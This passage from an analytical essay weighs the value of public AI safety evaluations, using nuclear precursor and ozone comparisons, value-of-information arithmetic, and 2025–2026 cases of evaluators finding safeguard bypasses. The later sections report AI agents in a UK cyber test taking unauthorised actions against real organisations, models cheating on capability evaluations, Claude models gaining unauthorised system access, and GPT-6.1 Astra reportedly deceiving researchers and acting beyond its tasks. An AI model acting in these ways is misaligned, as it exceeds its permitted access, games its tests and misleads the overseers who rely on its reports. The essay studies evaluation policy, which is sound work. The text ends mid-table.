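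The most recent significant precursor listed in the 2024 description is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002, inspectors found that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held in the reactor's high-pressure water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years. Anyone judging safety only by meltdowns would have seen nothing wrong, because the last one in the United States was in 1979.

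The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) also took account of two other faults. Debris could have blocked the emergency sump, which collects escaped water so that pumps can return it to the core, and could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The most likely path to core damage had three steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lid bursts and causes a large leak within the year | 0.03 |
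| Debris blocks the sump | 0.2 |
| The cooling system does not recover | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.0048 |

Other paths, mostly through smaller leaks, bring the total to 0.006. The normal yearly probability of a large leak is five in a million, so the cavity made a large leak 6,000 times as likely.

The figure is imprecise because experts had to estimate how fast the cavity might have grown, and the 0.2 for the sump is a middle value from a range of 0.1 to 0.4. When the commission tried other assumptions, the score ranged from about five in a thousand to nearly one in ten.

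The 0.006 figure measures how close the plant came to core damage in the year before the cavity was found, but the benefit of finding it lies in the months afterward. According to Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*, laboratory tests indicated that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months. If the lid had then burst and caused a large leak, the same sump figures would put the probability of core damage at 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The inspection prevented a risk of that size only if nobody else would have found the cavity in time.

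Precursors also provide a measure that can rise or fall while the number of disasters stays at zero. The table groups the significant precursors since 1978 and sums their scores to give a rough expected number of core-damage accidents.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1979 | 13 | 0.39 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

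The fall is too large to be due to chance, although a 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco plant, scored at 0.3, accounts for most of the first row. The commission leaves out Three Mile Island because the core was actually damaged. The scores do not show who deserves credit for the fall. Regulators, plant operators and equipment makers all contributed, and analysts' models have changed since the 1970s.

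AI evaluators could copy the reporting more easily than the scoring. A way around a safeguard against biological weapons advice looks like a precursor event. To score it, an analyst would need the probability that a malicious person finds it, that the advice is good enough, that the person gets the materials, that the weapon works and that nobody intervenes. Most of these steps have no test like the one Davis-Besse's owners ran on a pump. If each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 12. If all five are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 243.

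Cyberattacks are a better prospect, because evaluators already measure whether models can complete some steps of an attack on practice networks. Evaluators would still have to estimate how real defenders respond and whether an attacker who fails at one step finds another route.

Even without scores, a count of serious flaws over time would be useful if developers had to report them under fixed rules. Otherwise the count might rise only because evaluators were looking harder, or fall only because developers had stopped reporting flaws to them.

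### A world without the ozone treaty

The third approach is to simulate the disaster. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Someone who looks only at today's ozone layer might conclude that scientists had exaggerated the danger.

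*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year without regulation, using a model that combines atmospheric chemistry, winds and the absorption of sunlight. In the model, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed fairly stable until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, as cooling set off the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

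This is much better evidence than an expert's impression of what might have happened, because the important links are physical and the emissions largely determine the damage. Chemists can measure the reactions in a laboratory, and modellers can run the same kind of model with the actual emissions and check its results against measured ozone.

The simulated emissions depend on an assumption about what people would have done. At 3% growth, yearly production in 2065 would be almost four times that in 2020, while at 1% it would be only about one and a half times as high. Governments are also unlikely to have done nothing for decades while sunburn got worse. If they would have signed a similar treaty ten years later, or if companies would have switched to other chemicals, the treaty prevented only the damage from that delay, not the whole loss by 2065. The simulation convincingly shows what unlimited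 CFC production would have done, and therefore that the threat was real, but it does not by itself measure the treaty's counterfactual value.

AI risks depend more on human choice than on physics. Epidemiologists can simulate how a released pathogen would spread, and engineers can simulate how a power cut would affect hospitals, which helps to estimate the size of a loss. But no tested theory predicts the human behaviour that determines whether anyone would have released the pathogen and whether an AI model's help would have made the difference. Loss of control over an AI system is even harder to predict, because it would depend on how a future model behaves in situations that nobody has yet observed. Simulation can therefore inform L in the expected-loss formula, but p₀ and p₁ have to come from other sources, usually expert forecasts.

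## When does testing an AI model reduce risk?

A test result has value only if someone acts differently because of it. A report that lists many flaws but changes no decisions does not make a disaster less likely.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that continuing to test an AI agent already in use does not change a company's expected losses if the company cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. In either case, the company wastes what it spends on the tests. A testing budget therefore makes sense only if the company also has the staff and money to act on the results.

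### The gain from a second test

A test's detection rate is the share of dangerous models it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable models it flags as dangerous. The value of information is the gain from deciding with the test result rather than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally, so real decision-makers may gain less.

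Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formula for medical tests, and trace it back to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts. For a developer that releases its model unless a test raises an alarm, the gain from adding a public test to the developer's own is

gain = p × ΔD × s × L − [p × ΔD + (1 − p) × ΔF] × C.

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the loss if the developer releases a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and s is the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent. C is the cost of responding to an alarm. ΔD and ΔF are the amounts by which the public test raises the overall detection and false alarm rates. The first term is the harm avoided, and the second is the cost of the extra alarms, both true and false. The total does not yet subtract the cost of running the test.

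ΔD can be much smaller than the public test's own detection rate. If a dangerous model is detected when either test flags it, and the tests' errors are independent, the combined detection rate is 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂). For example, a developer's test that catches 50% of dangerous models and a public test that catches 40% together catch 70%, so the public test adds 20 percentage points. Böttcher and Felder assume independence but warn that real test results may be correlated. A public evaluator that used the same questions as the developer would tend to miss the same models. In this example, the combined rate would be 50% at worst, and 90% at best, if the public test caught only models the developer's test missed.

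### One release decision

As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion in losses. Extra safeguards would prevent 80% of those losses. A public test raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% and the false alarm rate by three percentage points. Each alarm costs $200 million in delay and extra safeguards.

- Harm avoided: 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.8 × $50 billion = $160 million.
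- Cost of extra alarms: (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.03) × $200 million = about $7 million.

The public test is worth about $153 million for this one release, before the cost of running it. The extra alarms include about seven false ones for every true one. That ratio is acceptable here because a true alarm gains $39.8 billion and a false one costs $200 million, so it is worth accepting up to 199 false alarms for each true one. Doctors face the same trade-off, and *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes it as an exchange rate between false positives and true positives.

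The answer depends heavily on p, the chance that the model is dangerous. If p were below about one in 1,300, the losses from false alarms would exceed the losses the test prevented.

### What the developer would have done anyway

The formula assumes that the developer adds no extra safeguards unless a test raises an alarm. With these figures, that rule is a poor choice for society. The table compares three rules, assuming a 5% false alarm rate for the developer's own test.

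| When the developer adds safeguards | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test raises an alarm | $400m | $11.8m | $388.2m |
| Either test raises an alarm | $560m | $18.5m | $541.5m |
| Always | $800m | $200m | $600m |

Putting safeguards on every model would do better than both tests together. The public test is worth $153 million only because the developer would otherwise follow the first rule.

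A developer might well release a model without safeguards, because other people bear most of the loss. For example, a developer might bear a tenth of the harm and the full $200 million cost of the safeguards. After a clean result from its own test, it would expect the safeguards to save it about $42 million, so it would release the model without them. If a public evaluation raised an alarm, the estimated chance of danger would rise to 12% and the developer's expected saving to about $480 million, so it would add the safeguards. A developer that would bear less than about 4% of the loss would leave them out despite the alarm.

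### Results that nobody acts on

If the developer ignores the public test, the $160 million and the $7 million both fall to zero, leaving only the cost of testing. If it responds to half of the true alarms and half of the false ones, the gain is about $77 million.

Even a company that pays for its own tests may be slow to act on the results. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews for a recruitment firm. From March to August 2026, reviewers produced new scores roughly every fortnight, but the firm changed the live agent's behaviour only three times. The agent improved, but no entry in the record of code changes cites a test result, and Zhang and Esposito could not say whether the testing caused any of the improvement.

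How much a test reduces risk also depends on what the developer promises to do about the result. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' published safety frameworks, describes one framework that used to rule out releasing a model if evaluations showed high risk. The later version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the release example, safeguards would avoid $160 million of expected harm. Stopping the release would avoid $200 million, but the public would lose the model's benefits. The change to the framework matters little if the safeguards work that well, but if they stopped only 20% of the harm, the test would avoid only $40 million.

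Competition can also discourage developers from acting on test results, because a developer that delays its model to fix a flaw may lose customers to one that does not. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists rivalry between leading developers among the barriers that can stop anyone from acting on reliable results.

Publishing test results lets people outside the developer act on them. A developer that might ignore a private report has more reason to respond to one that its customers and legislators will read. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), though, outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an exception, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish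 its findings without their approval.

### How a clean result can do harm

A public test can have negative value even if the developer interprets it correctly. Suppose the developer in the example would bear 60% of the loss. After a clean result from its own test, the chance of danger is about 1.1%. Safeguards would then save the developer an expected $255 million and cost $200 million, so without a public test it would add them to every model.

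If a public test then also comes back clean, the chance of danger falls to about 0.7%. The safeguards would now save the developer only $159 million, so it drops them, even though they would still save society $264 million. The developer has moved from the last row of the table to the second, and the public test has made society $58 million worse off per release.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a theoretical model of people who get advice from an AI system. Advice can make their final decisions worse if it leads them to stop checking before the advice is accurate enough to replace the checks. A perfect test would not have this problem.

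Developers may also treat a pass as stronger evidence of safety than it is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can be used to justify releasing a model even when they miss the failures that matter most. In the example, a clean public result should lower the developer's estimate of the danger by less than 40%. A developer that took it as proof of safety might drop monitoring or access controls that were still well worth keeping. The AI Security Institute's policy of never endorsing a model as safe gives some protection against this.

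A public test could increase risk if a developer treated it as a second opinion and added safeguards only when both tests raised an alarm. If the tests were independent, the detection rate would fall from 50% to 20%, and society would lose about $229 million per release, even after counting the savings from fewer false alarms.

Finally, public testing could lead the developer to do less of its own. If the developer's detection rate fell from 50% to 40%, the combined rate would be 64%, and the harm avoided would fall from $160 million to $112 million. If the developer stopped testing, the detection rate would be lower than before the public evaluator existed.

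### What thousands of clean trials prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without harm,

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If a dangerous model does harm once in a million uses and an acceptable one never does, 10,000 trials without harm lower the odds that a model is dangerous by about 1%. Someone who started with a 2% probability of danger should end with 1.98%. The table applies the formula to other harm rates.

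| How often a dangerous model does harm | Fall in the odds of danger after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.99% | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 23,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 230,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 2.3 million |

Kaur usually compares the dangerous model with one that does harm half as often. These two are harder to tell apart, which doubles the number of trials needed and halves the 1% shift to 0.5%.

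A model that did harm once in a million uses would do harm about 100 times a day if it answered 100 million requests a day. Tests that find no failures are much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to provide strong evidence about harms that occur once in 100 requests, but a model that did harm once in 1,000 requests would pass without a single failure 59% of the time.

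How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. In the release example, releasing the model without the extra safeguards is right for society only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 199, and they start at 1 to 49. If the dangerous model did harm once in a million uses, lowering the odds that far would take about 1.4 million trials without harm.

These calculations treat every trial as independent, but test designers often write many variants of the same prompt. With 25 variants of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 10,000 trials provide only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones.

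Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed attack cuts the odds of danger ninefold. Under Kaur's usual comparison, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to cut the odds as much if harm occurs once in 1,000 trials. If the attack also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence. Evaluators can measure the success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model they know to be dangerous, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report it. An expert who adapts 100 prompts to the model's replies has run only one trial, because each prompt depends on the last.

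Running more trials doesn't cover a danger that nobody thought to test for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. On the others, a model could improve its score by avoiding minor failures while the serious ones remained.

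A clean result also goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without testing, the recruitment firm could no longer have told whether its agent had changed as much as it did in its largest update. The estimate is rough, with a range of one to 21 weeks, and applies to one agent. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers often change their systems without giving outside evaluators early access to reassess them.

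### Cheap tests and demanding ones

Evaluators know a model can do a dangerous task if it completes the task in testing, but if it fails, they may not have found the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in an initial test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

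The amount of computing that evaluators allow can make a similar difference. They usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. A developer that planned to add safeguards at eight hours would have seen no reason to add them after the test with the lower cap.

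The gap between what models score under a fixed compute budget and what they can score with a larger one seems to be growing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models generally scored higher than older ones when given large budgets. A test with a fixed cap could therefore miss a larger number of dangerous models each year. Larger budgets do not help on every task, though, since every model stopped improving within the usual budget on a set of medical questions.

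Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut that would not exist on a real network, the result may be a false alarm.

Developers have to spend time and money on demanding tests, so a regulator has to decide how much testing it can fairly require. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss this decision for the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for serious risks. They suggest weighing the information a test provides against its burden, which includes the computing it needs and how much it interferes with the developer's business.

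They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For software flaws, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code containing the flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. If the model succeeds, the regulator could then use BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to cost the most to run.

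Giving a second test only to models that pass the first is sound only if the first test saves resources by making the task easier. HonestCyberEval does this, so failing it is evidence that a model would also fail the harder test. A low token cap also saves resources, but it makes the task harder, so a dangerous model could fail the first test and never reach the second.

Mougan and colleagues say that regulators still lack a method for weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. The value-of-information formula could do this, if someone can estimate its inputs. In the release example, each percentage point added to the detection rate avoids $8 million of expected harm. A more demanding test that added five points would justify up to $40 million in extra burden, minus the cost of any additional alarms.

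### Effects beyond one release

Public testing can reduce risk before any test happens. A developer that expects an outside team to attack its safeguards has a reason to strengthen them first, much as carmakers may have improved side-impact protection before the standard took effect. If this preparation lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 2% to 1.8%, the harm avoided in the release example would rise from $160 million to $204 million. The evaluator would also find fewer dangerous models, so anyone who judged it by its discoveries would think it had become less useful.

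Estimates of how strongly AI developers respond to the prospect of a test are guesswork. An analyst could check whether developers' safeguards improve faster in areas that public evaluators have announced they will test. Even if they do, the developers might have prepared for the test without making the model safer, for example by training it to refuse familiar prompts. Evaluators can limit this by keeping some tests secret.

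Other people also reuse evaluators' tools. For example, the AI Security Institute has published its Inspect software and a toolkit for running tests of AI agents safely. Such tools save teams the cost of building a replacement if they had no equally good free option. But evaluators who share a tool can miss the same problems, which makes a second test less useful.

Governments can gain time to prepare. Bova and colleagues model how long a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. If a model's ability has passed a danger threshold by an amount d, and the tests above that threshold are equally sensitive throughout, then

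chance that evaluators have noticed = 1 − e^(−rd),

where r is the sensitivity of the tests. Let d count the number of times that the length of hacking task a model can complete has doubled since it passed the threshold. The AI Security Institute's estimate, based on tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, is that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If r is 1, evaluators notice after an average of 4.7 months. Doubling the sensitivity would halve the delay and give the government about ten weeks' more notice.

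Using too small a budget could delay detection far longer. Going from two hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so at the same pace the test with the smaller budget would first show a 14-hour ability about 13 months after the test with the larger one.

If an evaluation gives early warning of a dangerous ability, a government could use the extra time to fix weaknesses in hospital or power networks, or to prepare rules for the next models. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations can give society early warning, but doubt that evaluations can reliably predict what future models will do. Evaluators often look for lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but this gives no warning if both appear in the same model.

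## What have public AI evaluations changed so far?

Developers have described several changes they made after a public evaluator tested their products. OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest accounts in September 2025, each in a post about its work with Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre, then called CAISI.

### Flaws that developers fixed in 2025

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

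CAISI was testing a product that OpenAI had already released, so OpenAI's own tests had presumably missed the flaws. CAISI thought at first that the flaws were useless to attackers and changed its mind only after further analysis. OpenAI's staff might have made the same mistake, but nobody has said how long they would have taken to find and understand the flaws. The fix prevented whatever attackers would have done in that time, probably hijacking accounts and stealing data rather than causing a catastrophe.

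From May to August 2025, the AI Security Institute tried to get past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product's settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. By the end, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

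Some of the flaws would have been hard for an attacker to find without the help OpenAI gave the institute. OpenAI had shared non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Fixing such a flaw prevents less harm than its severity suggests, though it may still matter against an attacker with far more time than the testers had.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more far-reaching change. British and American testers found a range of weaknesses in the classifiers protecting its Claude models. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. Restructuring can be worth much more than a patch. Suppose a safeguard has 20 weaknesses, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance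 of finding each one in a given month. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 64%. Patching a single weakness lowers it to 62%, while a redesign that removes ten lowers it to 40%.

Other accounts of these cases add little independent evidence. NIST cites the two companies' posts as evidence of concrete improvements from CAISI's work, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the same posts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* calls the flaws "previously undiscovered", but that doesn't establish whether the developers would soon have found them anyway.

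### Later cases

In 2026, the AI Security Institute found a general way around the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model's successor in July, says that the institute found general ways around the new model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch.

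OpenAI's report also describes the other testing, which helps in judging how much the institute added. Four private organisations had access for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for attacks. The best attack this search found succeeded 10% of the time at first, and never after further fixes. The institute's repeated success alongside this other testing is good evidence that it added something, but it is not conclusive, because OpenAI does not say whether the private testers found any of the same flaws, or who found them first.

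It is harder to judge how much harm the fixes prevented. The institute expects further testing to find similar ways around the safeguards, so OpenAI may have fixed only a few of many vulnerabilities. Real attackers would need longer than the institute did because they lack its inside information, but they do not need to find the same vulnerability.

A major change in 2026 began with a private test. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of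 the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic restored access worldwide.

The new classifier may have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot assess the government's case because the order gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The drawbacks are clearer. Customers lost access to the models for more than two weeks, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests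 than the old one.

CAISI's part in this is uncertain. If its tests persuaded officials to lift the restrictions sooner, their value was the extra days of use, which a count of flaws would miss. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decisions, and that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed to reopen access.

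Testing can itself be dangerous. In a British cyber evaluation that began in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

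Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. It might have done much of this anyway, since on 30 July, four days before the institute told OpenAI about the incident, it had reported three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The British incident also matters to any valuation, because if such tests carry even a small chance of serious damage, an analyst should subtract the expected loss from their benefits.

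Non-profits have prompted changes too. METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing.

These cases are a biased sample, because developers choose what to publish and have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed than one they left open. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of evaluations, tools and research projects, many of which may have changed nothing. For example, when the institute tested whether GPT-5.6 would sabotage safety research, it found no confirmed case of the model doing so unprompted. That result was valuable to the extent that a worse one would have delayed the release or changed the model.

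### Weighing the evidence in one case

Statistics are of little help with so few cases. Political scientists often face the same problem when they study a single war or revolution, and they use a method called process tracing. The researcher lists the rival explanations of an event, works out what evidence each would have left if it were true, and looks for that evidence.

Evidence that OpenAI had begun work on a fix before CAISI reported the flaw would rule out CAISI's report as the cause. An engineer's note giving the report as the reason for a change would strongly support the view that it was the cause, although the lack of a note would not disprove it. Much of what researchers find is equally likely whether or not the report caused the change, so they can't use it to decide between the two explanations.

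There is strong evidence that CAISI's report caused OpenAI to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it did, and the fix followed within a day. This evidence doesn't show whether the flaws would have stayed open without the report. The table uses invented percentages to compare two possibilities, that OpenAI would have found and fixed the flaws within three months without CAISI and that it would not have.

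| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if OpenAI would have fixed the flaws within three months | Chance if it would not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before the release missed the flaws | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day of the report | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| OpenAI publicly praised CAISI's work | 80% | 88% | 1.1 |

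If the pieces of evidence are independent, the researcher multiplies the ratios to get about 4. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 80% confident that the flaws would have stayed open for at least three months. The quick fix doesn't affect this estimate, although it is the most impressive part of the story. A more sceptical reader might put the first two ratios at 1.2 and 1.3 and the last at 1, and end up 61% confident.

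We can use these probabilities to estimate the value of CAISI's report. Suppose attackers had a 10% chance of finding the flaws in those three months and would have caused $20 million of damage. If we count no benefit in the cases where OpenAI would have fixed the flaws sooner, the report's expected benefit would be 0.8 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $1.6 million. That is about a sixth of the $10 million Congress gives the centre each year.

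In process tracing, statements also carry more weight when they do not serve the speaker's interests. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that the British institute beat GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so that admission is more convincing than the praise in the 2025 posts. The companies lost nothing by offering that praise, and it may have pleased two governments that could regulate them.

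Developers could provide much better evidence, without revealing any flaw, by publishing how many of a public evaluator's findings their private testers also found. Suppose a public evaluator reports 12 flaws and private testers, working separately on the same version of a model, report 20. If four flaws appear on both lists, eight of the evaluator's 12 were new. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. The private testers found a third of the evaluator's 12, so if they found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60, including 32 that neither team has found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the overlap for the cases above.

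### What developers test themselves

A developer's own tests can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so shelving it was probably expensive.

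An analyst therefore has to ask, as Link and Scott would, how well private testing would have replaced the public work and at what cost, rather than assume that nobody would have tested the models. Some private testing already exists. Developers hire outside testers and run bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report flaws, and Amazon's researchers found the problem with Fable 5.

Whatever would replace public evaluations is probably better for some dangers than for others. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. That motive is weaker for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as a biological attack. Government testers may also be hard to replace there. Anthropic writes that these testers bring expertise in intelligence analysis and national security, and that specialist teams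 can uncover complex attacks, while bug bounties supply many varied reports.

Defenders of public evaluation can reply that developers run internal tests and act on them partly because outsiders are watching. The day OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1, the AI Security Institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI could have expected the institute to run the same test on GPT-6.1. It had also seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three months earlier.

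The reply is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. OpenAI might have shelved the model for purely commercial reasons, and the two announcements could have fallen on the same day by chance. A record of the decision that mentioned the expected British tests would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has not published one.

There is better evidence that developers learn from public evaluators. OpenAI says its safeguards for AI agents incorporate lessons from earlier work on biological misuse, which included testing by the British institute. If a developer improves its own tests because of what it learned from outsiders, assuming it would have run the same tests anyway understates the outsiders' value. OpenAI has also asked US policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News. That suggests OpenAI finds the centre useful, though it may also want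 the government to test its rivals, or prefer voluntary testing to stricter rules.

Even a modest effect on how developers respond to their own test results could be worth a lot. In the earlier release example, the developer's own test avoided $400 million of expected harm if the developer acted on every alarm. If outside scrutiny raised the share of alarms the developer acted on from 80% to 90%, it would avoid another $40 million of expected harm per release. A public evaluator could not take credit for all of that reduction, because journalists, courts and legislators also put pressure on developers.

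### When the American centre stopped publishing

Economists look for natural experiments, events that change one thing for some people and not for others without a researcher arranging it. The pause in CAISI's public reports may offer a limited one. In June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its reports on AI models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Transformer reports that the testing itself continued. Comparing the periods before and after the pause could therefore show the value of publishing results, but not of testing.

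User behavior may be the best outcome to study. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the senator says that CAISI's published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses avoid unsafe products. An analyst could check this claim. Suppose American companies' use of a model fell by 15% in the month after CAISI reported flaws in it, while their use of similar models without a report fell by 5%. The report's apparent effect would be a drop of 10 percentage points. If equally flawed models released after June 2026 did not lose users in this way, the halt in CAISI's publishing probably did some harm.

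Developers' fixes would be a useful check. CAISI can still report flaws to developers privately, so a pause in publication alone should not much affect the number of fixes. If fixes became rarer after June, the cause might be something else, such as the upheaval at CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The pause is a poor explanation for this, because Anthropic released its two models on 9 June and most of their testing probably came before the pause. A better explanation may be that the British institute has far more money and more than three times the staff.

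The halt was also only partial. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). But the letter also cites a joint British and American assessment of the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July. An analyst could compare propaganda and censorship, on which CAISI stopped publishing, with cyber abilities, on which some of its results still appeared. American companies can also read the British institute's reports, so the comparison would miss any value those reports share with CAISI's.

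The larger obstacle is how much else changed in 2026.

| When | What changed | How it could distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
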